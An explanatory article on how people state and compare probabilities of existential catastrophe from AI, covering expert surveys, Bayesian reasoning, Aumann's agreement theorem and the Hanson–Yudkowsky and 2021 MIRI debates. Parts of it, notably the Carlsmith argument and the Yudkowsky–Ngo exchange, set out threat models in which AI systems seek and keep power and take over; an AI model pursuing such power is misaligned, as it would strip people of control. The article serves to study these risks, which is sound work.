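# Stating probabilities and intuitions in debates about AI risk, and whether disagreement shrinks

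## What is being estimated, and why put numbers on it?

The debate about existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is about whether advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover. Some authors also count a permanent loss of human control. People who have worked on the question for years put the probability, informally called "p(doom)", anywhere from far below 1% to above 99%. Many publish their figure with the arguments and hunches behind it, hoping to find where they disagree and, if possible, reach agreement.

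In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) sets out what he regards as the core argument for concern. A system that makes plans in pursuit of an objective has a reason to gain and keep power, since power helps with almost any objective. If people build such systems, make them more capable than humans and get the objectives wrong, they could permanently lose control of them. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not actively resist cleanup. Doubters question several of the steps, including those that involve acting in the physical world. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, argues that an AI system trying to build a lethal virus would more likely fail than succeed.

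### The outcome in question

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates extinction from irreversible collapse and from permanent disempowerment. If a small population survives, humanity is not extinct. Disempowerment can happen gradually, without a disaster. Each outcome has its own probability, so a person's estimate depends on which outcomes they include. Carlsmith uses a broad definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone.

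Other researchers define catastrophe by the number of deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* sets the threshold at the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, uses a far lower threshold of more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a probability above 10% of reaching that level within five years.

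Journalists and readers easily overlook these differences. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* places the 272 experts' result next to a 10% estimate of human extinction and presents it as the less alarming of two comparable figures. One commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, who keeps a database of such estimates, warns that most are not directly comparable, but still compares them and apologizes for doing so.

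### How far apart the estimates are

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed published AI researchers four times, most recently in December 2024. It published the results of that round in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes them. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

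The essayist Richard Hanania reports that in a December 2024 survey, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 1% or less, the median was 10%, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. He does not name AI Impacts, but this is probably its survey, because the date and median match and Portfolio reports a similar share of researchers, 26%, answering 25% or more. The mean is well above the median because a minority gave very high figures.

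*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a median of 5% for the same question in the 2023 round. The rise to 10% need not mean that individuals changed their minds, since AI Impacts draws a new sample each time. The wording also matters somewhat. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to one of three versions of the question, one of them limited to the next hundred years, and the 2023 medians were all 5% or 10%.

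That check does not answer the objection in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such questions promote the worry they measure, because all three versions mention extinction. Portfolio cites a different study, in which more than 4,000 AI researchers could name any concern and only 3% put existential risk first. The two results are compatible, since a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something else, but the second is a good reason not to conclude from the first that the profession is alarmed. The sample also has a gap in the other direction. The researchers who compiled it think it includes too few people from the leading AI companies, who now publish less at those venues.

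Individual figures are further apart. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to below 0.01%, for the machine learning pioneer Yann LeCun, but gives no outcome or date for either. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects statements by current and former company researchers, some of which are clearer about what is being estimated. A reader's comment under *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* gives the highest and lowest figures from a 2022 forecasting tournament among experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record on questions that usually resolved within about two years. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times'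 *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

| Who | Estimate | Outcome | By when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% | "doom", undefined | no date | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | extinction | three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | about 50% | extinction | no date | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
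| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | above 10% | extinction | ten years | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% | extinction | ten years | International Business Times |
| Median AI researcher, December 2024 | 10% | extinction or similar disempowerment | no date | Portfolio |
| Median expert | 10% | more than 10% of people die | 2100, if AI advances rapidly by 2030 | Forecasting Research Institute |
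| Joseph Carlsmith | about 5% in 2021, above 10% since May 2022 | permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone | 2070 | Carlsmith |
| Yann LeCun | below 0.01% | "doom", undefined | no date | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| 5th percentile of the 2022 tournament | about 0.0001% | extinction | 2100 | *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* |

Three rows of the table list a probability of exactly 10%, each for a different claim. An estimate's time frame can be lost as easily as the outcome it refers to. Hubinger spoke of the next ten years, but the summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the period as "this decade", which had less than half that time left.

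Who is asked matters at least as much as how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the organisers of a Harvard event asked their audience a nearly identical question, the median answer fell in the 40–60% band, but people who attend an event on AI extinction are not a representative sample. Answers from language models vary much less. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) sent the AI Impacts question to 241 models, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers surveyed in 2023. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably repeat what humans have published, including expert polls, so their agreement adds little evidence about the risk itself.

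### The vocabulary

A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability: someone with a credence of 30% in rain tomorrow expects rain on about three of ten such days. *Odds* restate a probability p as p/(1 − p), so that 10% becomes 1 to 9. A *prior* is the credence someone holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account, as when a doctor starts from how common a disease is and only then looks at the test. The *likelihood ratio* measures how strong the evidence is. If a positive test is ten times more probable in a sick patient than in a healthy one, the ratio is 10. These quantities fit together in one rule:

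new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose one person gives an AI catastrophe a probability of 10% and another gives it 0.1%, and both learn something that is ten times more probable if the catastrophe is coming than if it is not. The first person's odds rise from 1/9 to 10/9, a probability of about 53%, and the second person's rise from 1/999 to 10/999, about 1%. The first estimate moves by 43 percentage points and the second by less than one, although both people treated the evidence in the same way. People who compare such estimates therefore often use *log odds*, the logarithm of the odds, on which both estimates move by the same amount. LeCun's and Yampolskiy's estimates differ by a factor of at least ten million in odds, so moving someone from the first to the second would take evidence with a likelihood ratio at least that large.

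People disagree about where a prior should come from. One source is a *reference class*, the set of past cases used to estimate how often something happens. For example, an insurer pricing a policy for a new driver looks at other new drivers. For AI, one person may choose earlier technologies, none of which ended humanity, while another may choose encounters between a more capable species and a less capable one. Forecasting from a reference class is called taking the *outside view*, and reasoning from how the particular case works is called taking the *inside view*. A couple who estimate how long their new kitchen will take by adding up the days for each job are using the inside view. Their neighbour, who expects a delay because every other kitchen in the street ran two months late, is using the outside view.

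A *crux* is a question whose answer would change someone's credence in the disputed claim. For example, one person's credence would drop from 40% to 5% if they learned that engineers can reliably give an AI system the objectives they intend. Whether engineers can do this is a crux for that person. To *operationalise* a claim is to restate it so that observers could agree whether it came true. "AI will cause mass unemployment" might become "the official US unemployment rate will exceed 15% in some month before 2035".

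### Reasons for stating a number

People can agree on a phrase but have different probabilities in mind. Sherman Kent, who worked on intelligence estimates at the CIA, gives an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his office called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent meant about a 65% chance, but when he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), Richards Heuer describes a more systematic test in which 23 NATO officers read sentences that differed only in the expression of probability and wrote down the percentage each one conveyed. They broadly agreed on "better than even" but differed widely on most of the other expressions.

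The AI debate also has phrases for risk that fit very different probabilities. According to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. A reader who puts that risk at 2% and one who puts it at 40% could both agree with him. Company leaders likewise called the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" in a 2023 statement without having to say how large they thought the risk was.

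Observers can also score a numerical forecast once the outcome is known. Forecasters commonly use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, so if the event does not happen, a forecast of 10% scores 0.01 and a forecast of 90% scores 0.81. Carlsmith chose 2070 as his date partly because he and many of his readers can expect to live to see the claims confirmed or falsified. Scoring works poorly for extinction, because nobody would be left to score the event and survival does little to distinguish between low estimates. If one person put the risk over ten years at 0.1% and another put it at 10%, surviving those years would favour the first by a likelihood ratio of only 0.999/0.9, or about 1.1. This partly supports the complaint of Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist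 at the AI Now Institute, who told Scripps News that scientific claims must be open to disproof. Scoring is more useful for forecasts of nearer events, because many of them can be checked at a time.

Carlsmith gives a more modest reason for using numbers. He calls his 5% estimate "highly-unstable" and writes that he mainly hopes to lay out the arguments in a way that helps productive debate, rather than to push for a specific figure. He attaches a probability to each premise of his argument, so a critic can say which one looks wrong and by how much. He adds that people who try to influence the future are betting on it whether or not they make an explicit forecast.

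Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, wants policy debates about AI to start from a reference set of probabilities, so that a speaker can say "I am much less concerned than these people" and explain why. He says participants in AI hearings and workshops assume the risk is large enough to matter, but hardly anyone states what probability they start from. His model is the regular surveys of professional forecasters that economists have used for inflation since the 1960s. Karger concedes that researchers do not yet know how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events. His proposal could still be useful, though, because even an inaccurate reference point can help people identify where they disagree.

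### Why people state intuitions as well

Two people can accept the same arguments and weigh them differently. Carlsmith discusses a popular analogy in which humans should be careful about creating something more intelligent than themselves, just as chimpanzees would have been wise to be careful about creating humans. He calls this "suggestive, but far from airtight", because chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice, and because humans, unlike chimpanzees, will have a say in how the new agents turn out. He still finds that some of the worry persists, but another reader could grant the same points and find that almost none of it does. They would disagree only about how much weight the analogy deserves, and unless they both say so, they will keep looking for a flaw in each other's logic.

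Intuition can also change an estimate after the arithmetic is done. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, the author assigned probabilities to 11 claims, calculated a risk of about 37.5%, and found that this "seemed far too high". The author then applied several corrections for bias and for factors outside the model, and arrived at 3.38%. Together, the corrections divided the odds by about 17, so a reader who saw only the 11 claims would miss the step that changed the estimate most.

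### A short chronology

- 2008: Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debates the economist Robin Hanson online about how suddenly AI could outgrow human control.
- 2016: AI Impacts runs its first survey of AI researchers.
- April 2021: Carlsmith publishes his estimate of about 5% by 2070.
- Late 2021: Yudkowsky and several other AI safety researchers, Christiano among them, publish long written debates.
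- 2022: the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament brings superforecasters and experts together.
- May 2023: leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sign the one-sentence statement on extinction risk.
- 2023: the Forecasting Research Institute runs an adversarial collaboration, a joint project in which opponents agree in advance on what evidence would move them, between a concerned and a skeptical group.
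- December 2024: AI Impacts fields its fourth survey.
- September 2025: Yudkowsky and Nate Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- September 2026: Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, Hubinger publicly gives his figure of more than 10%, and p(doom) becomes a subject for the general press.

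## Should people who share their estimates end up agreeing?

### Aumann's theorem

A theorem about probability gives some support to people who publish their estimates of AI risk in order to reach agreement. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that under certain conditions, two people who know each other's credences must have the same credence, even if they have seen different evidence and never share it.

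The conditions are strict. Both people need a common prior, meaning that without any evidence they would agree on the probability of every possible state of the world. Both must update on their evidence using Bayes' rule, which turns a prior into a *posterior*. Their posteriors must also be *common knowledge*, meaning that each knows the other's posterior, each knows that the other knows it, and so on indefinitely. According to Aumann, two people who tell each other their posteriors and trust each other meet this last condition.

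The proof starts by dividing the possible states of the world into groups. Each of Alice's groups contains states that her evidence does not let her tell apart, and Bob has groups of his own. Suppose Alice's posterior for an event A is q₁, Bob's is q₂, and both facts are common knowledge. Then there is a set of states, P, that both know to contain the true state, that each knows the other knows to contain it, and so on. P consists of whole groups of Alice's, and her posterior is q₁ in every one of them. For each such group Pⱼ, therefore:

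p(A and Pⱼ) = q₁ × p(Pⱼ)

Adding up the groups gives p(A and P) = q₁ × p(P). Bob's groups also fill P exactly, so the same addition gives p(A and P) = q₂ × p(P), and q₁ must equal q₂. Similarly, if 40% of the pupils in every class at a school are girls, then 40% of the whole school are girls. If every pupil also plays in exactly one sports team, the share of girls cannot be 50% in every team.

Aumann called the mathematics trivial, but the conclusion surprised economists. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) recall in *Rational Dialogues* that neither they nor their adviser Kenneth Arrow could believe it when they came across the paper in 1977.

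### Nine states and four announcements

Aumann's theorem applies to people whose posteriors are already common knowledge. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows how two people with a common prior can reach that point. They take turns stating their posteriors and revise them each time, and they eventually agree as long as each person's information divides the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups.

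The example for this result has nine equally likely states, and the event is that the state is 3 or 4. Alice learns only whether the state is in {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} or {7,8,9}, and Bob learns only whether it is in {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} or {9}. The true state is 1, so the event is false, but neither can tell.

Alice speaks first. She knows that the state is 1, 2 or 3, and one of those three belongs to the event, so she says 1/3. She would also have said 1/3 in {4,5,6}, but in {7,8,9} she would have said 0, so her answer rules out 7, 8 and 9. Bob knows that the state is 1, 2, 3 or 4 and says 1/2. He would have said 0 if it had been 5 or 6, so his answer rules those out. Alice then repeats 1/3. If she had started with {4,5,6}, she would have learned from Bob's answer that the state was 4, and she would now say 1. Her second 1/3 therefore rules out 4, which leaves Bob with 1, 2 and 3, and he says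 1/3 as well.

| Speaker | Announcement | Rules out | Still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | 1 to 6 |
| Bob | 1/2 | 5, 6 | 1 to 4 |
| Alice | 1/3 | 4 | 1 to 3 |
| Bob | 1/3 | nothing | 1 to 3 |

Bob moves all the way to Alice's estimate and she does not move at all, so this is not a compromise. The example also shows why common knowledge is more than each person knowing the other's estimate. Before anyone spoke, Alice could work out that Bob's posterior was 1/2, and Bob could work out that hers was 1/3. But Bob thought the state might be 4, and in that case Alice would not have known whether his posterior was 1/2 or 0. They could disagree as long as doubts like this remained.

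People who agree in this way may still know less than if they had shared their evidence. Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a coin in secret and estimate the probability that the coins match. Each says 1/2 whatever the result of their own toss, so they agree at once, although showing each other the coins would settle the question. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare. With probability 1, a single step brings both people to the posterior they would reach by pooling their evidence.

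The 1982 paper also describes rare cases in which two people repeat the same conflicting posterior probabilities for any chosen number of rounds and then suddenly agree. *Rational Dialogues* proves that any finite series of stated probabilities could begin a rational conversation, unless someone claims certainty and another person then disagrees. A transcript of an argument about AI therefore cannot prove by itself that either side was irrational. This is a weak defence of both sides, though, because the examples use states and probabilities chosen to produce these unusual results.

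### How much conversation agreement needs

The computer scientist Aaronson (2004), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, suspected that honest people disagree because reaching agreement would take too long. He found that it need not. Let ε be the largest gap that two people are willing to accept, and δ the probability they will accept of ending up further apart than that. If they have a common prior and take turns stating their estimates, they need at most

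1/(δε²) messages.

The two people need at most 1/(0.1 × 0.01), or 1,000, messages to come within 10 percentage points of each other with 90% probability. For a gap of one point and a probability of 99%, the limit is a million messages. Aaronson also suggests a looser standard, writing that the world would be remarkably different if any two people could talk for an hour about the probability of a given rise in sea level and come within 25 points of each other three times out of four. By his formula, that takes at most 64 messages. These limits do not depend on how much the two people know.

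This is because estimates cannot keep moving forever between 0 and 1. While the two people are still likely to disagree by more than ε, their estimates move in steps of roughly ε in directions neither can predict, and a random walk like this reaches 0 or 1 after about 1/ε² steps. In the exact proof, each message raises the average of the squared estimate by more than δε², and that average cannot exceed 1.

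The guarantee holds with high probability rather than in every case, and *The Communication Cost of Agreement* points out that for particular combinations of evidence even approximate agreement can take far longer. The calculations are a more serious problem. Aaronson designed a method by which people with limited computing power could imitate ideal reasoners, but its running time grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), and he admits that it is not practical. Even for the loose standard in the sea-level example, that expression is about 262,000. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), which extends his approach to many agents and tasks, describes the numbers of agents, tasks and possible states as fundamental barriers. Aaronson, however, concluded that complexity is a smaller obstacle than it seems, and that the more important question is why people's priors differ.

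His paper also gives a simple way to check whether a real conversation meets the conditions. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks it is 90%. If they have a common prior, her best guess for his next estimate is 90%. He will combine what he learns from her number with what he already knew, and she can't predict whether the result will be above or below 90%. Hanson (2002) proved in *Disagreement is unpredictable* that, in general, neither person can publicly predict whether the other's next estimate will be higher or lower than their own. In the AI debate, however, someone who puts the risk at 50% and says so to someone who puts it at 1% can be nearly sure that the reply will be below 50%. At least one of the theorem's conditions must therefore be false for these people.

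### Cowen and Hanson on honest disagreement

The economists Cowen and Hanson (2004) argue in *Are Disagreements Honest?* that most disagreements are not honest. They call a disagreement honest if both people respect each other's abilities and state their best estimate of the truth. In their main example, John and Mary each see a car speed away. He thinks it was an old tan Ford, and she thinks it was a newer brown Chevy. If Mary wants to know what car it was, she has no reason to trust her impression more than John's just because it is hers. She might have better eyesight, but then John should trust her impression more too. If they are unsure whose eyesight is better, they can pool their evidence about that as well.

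Cowen and Hanson argue that this holds under much weaker conditions than Aumann's. John and Mary need not be certain that they heard each other correctly or that both are sincere. If each thinks there is only a small chance of a misunderstanding, the gap between their estimates must also be small. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* describes weaker notions, such as common belief, for cases where strict common knowledge seems impossible. Cowen and Hanson also allow for bias, as long as each person has a rational core that can correct for it. They compare this to a company whose employees are often irrational but whose chief executive treats their statements as data.

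Cowen and Hanson cannot relax the condition of a common prior, so they ask which differences in priors people themselves consider acceptable. People tend to think that they reason better than others. Cowen and Hanson cite a survey in which 94% of university professors rated themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague. If John's prior tells him that he reasons better than Mary, and hers tells her the opposite, they can disagree about almost anything forever. Yet people readily criticise others for self-flattering beliefs. Cowen and Hanson tentatively conclude that typical disagreements are dishonest, because people break a rule that they apply to everyone else. In this account, most people are sincere in what they say but deceive themselves.

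Cowen and Hanson support this with a rough calculation. Someone is *meta-rational* if they seek the truth and follow this rule. If one in ten thousand of the world's two million academics were meta-rational, and each academic had a thousand long conversations, about ten pairs should have found each other and ended their dishonest disagreements. Cowen and Hanson know of no such pair, apart from some cult-like or fan-like relationships. They also observe that people who learn about the theory still disagree, including with one another. In the AI debate, for example, Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is thanked in the paper for his comments, still disagreed when they debated AI in 2008.

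The evidence for this diagnosis is indirect. Professors may overrate their own teaching without this distorting their estimates of AI risk, and the calculation assumes that meta-rational people would recognise each other in conversation. The argument's more persuasive claim is that someone who stays at 40% after learning that a well-informed person is at 1% should have a reason to trust their own judgment more, beyond the fact that it is theirs.

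### Different priors, limited computation and evidence that is hard to share

Aumann himself raised the most obvious objection, that people who respect each other's opinions still "disagree heartily". He wrote that his theorem could therefore count as evidence against the assumption of a common prior. He did not consider this conclusive, because such people may suspect each other of systematic bias. But he thought exchanging estimates makes sense only as a way of exchanging information, and does nothing about "innate" differences in priors.

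Aaronson, like Cowen and Hanson, responds by asking where different priors come from. If John's prior differs from Mary's because he had different teachers, then the teachers are part of his evidence, and his real prior is whatever he believed before he met them. If we go back far enough, only genes are left to explain the difference, and DNA cannot encode an opinion on every topic that people argue about. Even if genes did explain it, John would have to admit that with Mary's genes he would have her opinion. This is a good reason for him to be less sure of his prior, but it does not give the two of them a common one, because it leaves open which prior a person with no history should have. Two people who choose different reference classes for AI may both accept the argument and still not know how much weight each class deserves.

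Another reply is that nobody can do the calculations. Hanson (2003), in *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, considers two people who would like to follow Bayes' rule but lack the computing power. If their estimates pass some easy consistency checks, they can knowingly disagree about a fact only if they also disagree about how large one person's errors are on average. Limited computing power therefore does not remove the problem, because their disagreement about those errors still needs explaining.

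The reply that best fits the AI debate is that a stated probability conveys too little. Aumann gives an example with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at first. Someone who tosses it once and sees heads gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, and so does someone who tosses it four times and sees three heads. A listener who hears only "2/3" can't tell which evidence is behind it. Ideal reasoners can work this out by exchanging further estimates, because each knows exactly how the other's estimates depend on the evidence. *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement* points out that a single error in these deductions ruins the process, and that it seems much easier for people to tell each other what they know. Many estimates of AI risk are also round numbers, and a figure of 10% gives almost no indication of whether it came from years of work on the problem or a moment's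 thought.

Sharing what they know does not always bring people to agree either. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, write that decision-makers often still disagree about a project after a thorough briefing on the relevant facts that are easy to communicate and a chance to discuss them. Someone who has trained AI systems for ten years, for example, may be unable to put their sense of how such systems fail into a briefing. Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012), in *Diverging Opinions*, note that people also often draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and that their disagreements last even when everyone involved knows about them.

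### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers study this problem as disagreement between *epistemic peers*, people with roughly the same information and ability to judge it. *Conciliationists* think someone who learns that a peer disagrees should move toward the peer's view, and some think both views deserve equal weight. Defenders of the *steadfast* view think a person may keep their original credence.

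Conciliationism, a view prominently defended by the philosopher David Christensen, is appealing in cases like splitting a restaurant bill. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each person's share in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Apart from the disputed calculation, neither has any reason to think that the other made the mistake, so both should become less confident. If they stayed just as confident, each could count every disagreement as the other's mistake and conclude after a hundred bills that the other was much worse at arithmetic, even though nobody had checked an answer.

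The best argument for the steadfast view uses the same bill. Suppose the correct share is $43. The prices on the bill support that answer even if one friend adds them up wrongly. If both friends have to move by the same amount, the one who calculated correctly gives up a well-founded belief because of the other's mistake. Some philosophers add that the same evidence can support more than one reasonable credence, so two people can disagree without either having made a mistake. This is more plausible for AI risk than for a restaurant bill, because nobody has a procedure that turns the evidence about AI into one correct probability. The difficulty with being steadfast is that people who reason badly usually feel as sure as people who reason well.

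Conciliationism has problems too. Most philosophers reject it, so a conciliationist who regards them as peers should become less confident in it. Splitting the difference can also give different results depending on the order in which people meet. Someone at 10% who splits the difference with a person at 50% moves to 30%, then to 60% after doing the same with a person at 90%. If they meet the same two people in the opposite order, they end up at 50%.

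Both views leave open who counts as a peer. The friends at the restaurant can compare their records on hundreds of past bills, and John and Mary can take an eye test, but nobody has a record of predicting whether new technologies will wipe out humanity. A superforecaster has a good record on short-range questions, while an AI researcher knows more about the systems, and it is unclear which matters more for a forecast fifty years out. People could judge each other by their views on related questions, such as how fast AI will improve or whether capable systems will seek power. But those who disagree about catastrophe often disagree about these too, so each side will find the other unreliable on the relevant questions.

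Cowen and Hanson suggest that people look for signs of self-deception, such as self-interest or an unwillingness to consider contrary arguments, and disagree only with those who show more of these signs than they do themselves. They warn that people who deceive themselves will pick whichever signs make their opponents look worse, and they admit they have no general method.

### Percentage points and log odds

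Two people who accept each other as peers and agree to meet in the middle still have to choose how to calculate the middle. Suppose one is at 0.1% and the other at 25%, the starting medians of the skeptical and concerned groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study. The average of the two percentages is about 12.6%, but the midpoint in log odds is about 1.8%. Averaging the percentages raises the skeptic's estimate more than a hundredfold and cuts the other person's by about half. With the log-odds midpoint, equally strong evidence would be needed to justify each person's change.

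Whether people seem to be converging also depends on the scale. If both receive evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, the skeptic moves to about 1% and the other person to about 77%. The gap between them grows from 25 to 76 percentage points but stays the same in log odds. The table shows the same example with other likelihood ratios, using base-10 log odds.

| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Starting at 0.1% | Starting at 25% | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log odds |
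|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.01% | 3.2% | 3.2 | 2.52 |
| 1 (no evidence) | 0.1% | 25% | 24.9 | 2.52 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 76.9% | 75.9 | 2.52 |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 99.7% | 49.7 | 2.52 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 99.9997% | 0.1 | 2.52 |

Reassuring evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1/10 instead shrinks the gap to about three percentage points, which a newspaper could report as near agreement. Strong enough evidence in either direction brings both people close to 0% or both close to 100%, so the gap in percentage points almost disappears. The ratio of the two estimates can shrink even when that gap grows. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 reduces the ratio from 250 to about 78, although it moves the two people further apart in percentage points.

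Percentage points matter to someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, because the expected loss is proportional to the probability. Log odds are better for checking whether two people interpret evidence the same way. The gap in log odds narrows only if something moves one person more than the other. This can happen when one of them learns what the other already knew, as in Aumann's coin tosses, or changes their mind about how strong a piece of evidence is.

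## How do people state intuitions they cannot prove?

### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

In late 2008, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether an AI system that can improve its own design would go from modest ability to overwhelming superiority very quickly. Yudkowsky thought this outcome, which they called "foom", was likely. Hanson expected the change to be spread across many organisations, with no single project far ahead.

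Hanson's reference class was the earlier jumps in economic growth that came with farming and later with industry. Growth sped up enormously both times, but the gains spread because groups picked up each other's inventions and no single invention outweighed all the others. He was willing to believe that machines would speed up growth again, but he expected the whole economy to grow, not just one part of it. Yudkowsky looked instead at the origin of human intelligence. Natural selection made fairly small changes to a primate brain, and the resulting species went to the moon, while chimpanzees made no comparable progress.

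Yudkowsky and Hanson each thought the other had picked the wrong cases. Yudkowsky objected that the human brain stayed the same throughout the farming and industrial revolutions, so those revolutions cannot show what happens once inventions improve the inventor. Hanson objected that abstractions such as "optimisation" and "recursion" are easy to make up, and he wanted to see them work where data is plentiful before anyone relied on them for a case with no data. Both objections are reasonable, but neither is a way to work out how far the other's estimate should move. Yudkowsky later called this kind of exchange "reference class tennis".

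They also disagreed about how far learning carries over from one subject to another. Yudkowsky pointed out that people can design cars even though they have no "Car Design Cortex" in the way they have a visual cortex. By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson expected AI systems to need separate training in many domains. In 2021 Yudkowsky said that the language model GPT-3 had a simpler design and generalised more widely than even he had argued for in 2008.

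Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, and Hanson wrote a further post in 2014, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, an online guide. Their book version includes several chapters on the disagreement itself, such as Yudkowsky's "True Sources of Disagreement" and Hanson's "What Core Argument?". After the 2011 debate, Hanson decided that the central question was how large the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are. A team that found one very large insight could pull far ahead, but he expected many small ones. In a conversation recorded by AI Impacts, he also asked people who worry about AI whether their reasoning should persuade outsiders, and what share of the people who agree with them do so for the same reasons.

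Another economist, writing for Econlib (2013), agreed with Hanson about the pace of change but was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all, arguing that people learn more about the world from observation than from imagination.

Yudkowsky explained in 2021 that he had chosen his arguments to overcome Hanson's objections and had paid too much attention to an audience that agreed with Hanson, which left him little time to ask how he might be wrong in the opposite direction. He still thought his argument about self-improvement was correct, but AI had first become powerful without any self-improvement, because companies trained it with far more computing power. Anyone who states intuitions in a debate risks neglecting other ways they could be wrong, because they choose which intuitions to state in response to their opponent's doubts.

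### The conversations of 2021

In autumn 2021 Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set up channels on the chat service Discord where he could argue with researchers who were less pessimistic. He argued first with Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, while Nate Soares of MIRI moderated. Paul Christiano, Carl Shulman, Rohin Shah and others joined later. MIRI published the transcripts almost unedited.

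Yudkowsky asked that nobody summarise him by naming his "main" argument. He said that people have different sticking points and that he responds to those. The argument he spends longest on may therefore be the one his listener found hardest to accept, rather than the one he gives the most weight.

Ngo opened on 5 September with a reason for optimism. He agreed that people would find it very hard to *align* an arbitrarily capable AI system (make it pursue the goals they intend), but he expected AI systems to eventually do most of that work themselves. He based this on an intuition that an AI system could understand the world far better than people do and still be much less of an agent, with no goals of its own. His example was a system trained only to prove theorems. He thought GPT-3 was some evidence for this, since it could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very goal-directed.

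Yudkowsky's intuition was that these abilities come together. He compared them to driving a red car and driving a blue one, tasks with so much in common that nobody can train a system to excel at the first and leave it incapable of the second. In his view, difficult science and taking over the world also have much in common, since both involve searching for actions that lead to a chosen outcome. He calls this *consequentialism*, a word that in ethics means judging actions by their results. He made an exception for theorems only mildly beyond human reach, which a system might prove with a huge store of shallow patterns. He said that if a proof alone could save the world, he would switch to that line of research at once.

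Ngo then argued that evolution had trained humans to survive and compete for power, but hardly at all to do science. A machine trained on science should therefore reach Einstein's level in science well before it became comparably good at seizing power. Yudkowsky accepted a version of this, but said Ngo would overestimate the gap until he knew what the two tasks had in common. When Ngo asked what that was, a little over an hour into their conversation, Yudkowsky replied that he had not had much luck explaining it to anyone.

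Three days later he tried some examples. A cat catches mice from many different starting positions, so he argued that something in it must be finding movements that end with a caught mouse, even if nobody can point to the part of the brain that does the searching. He then asked Ngo to imagine a time machine with no mind, which emits whatever signals will lead to more paperclips. He said it would be as dangerous as a clever machine with the same effect, because the danger comes from how well the signals are chosen and not from any thought behind them.

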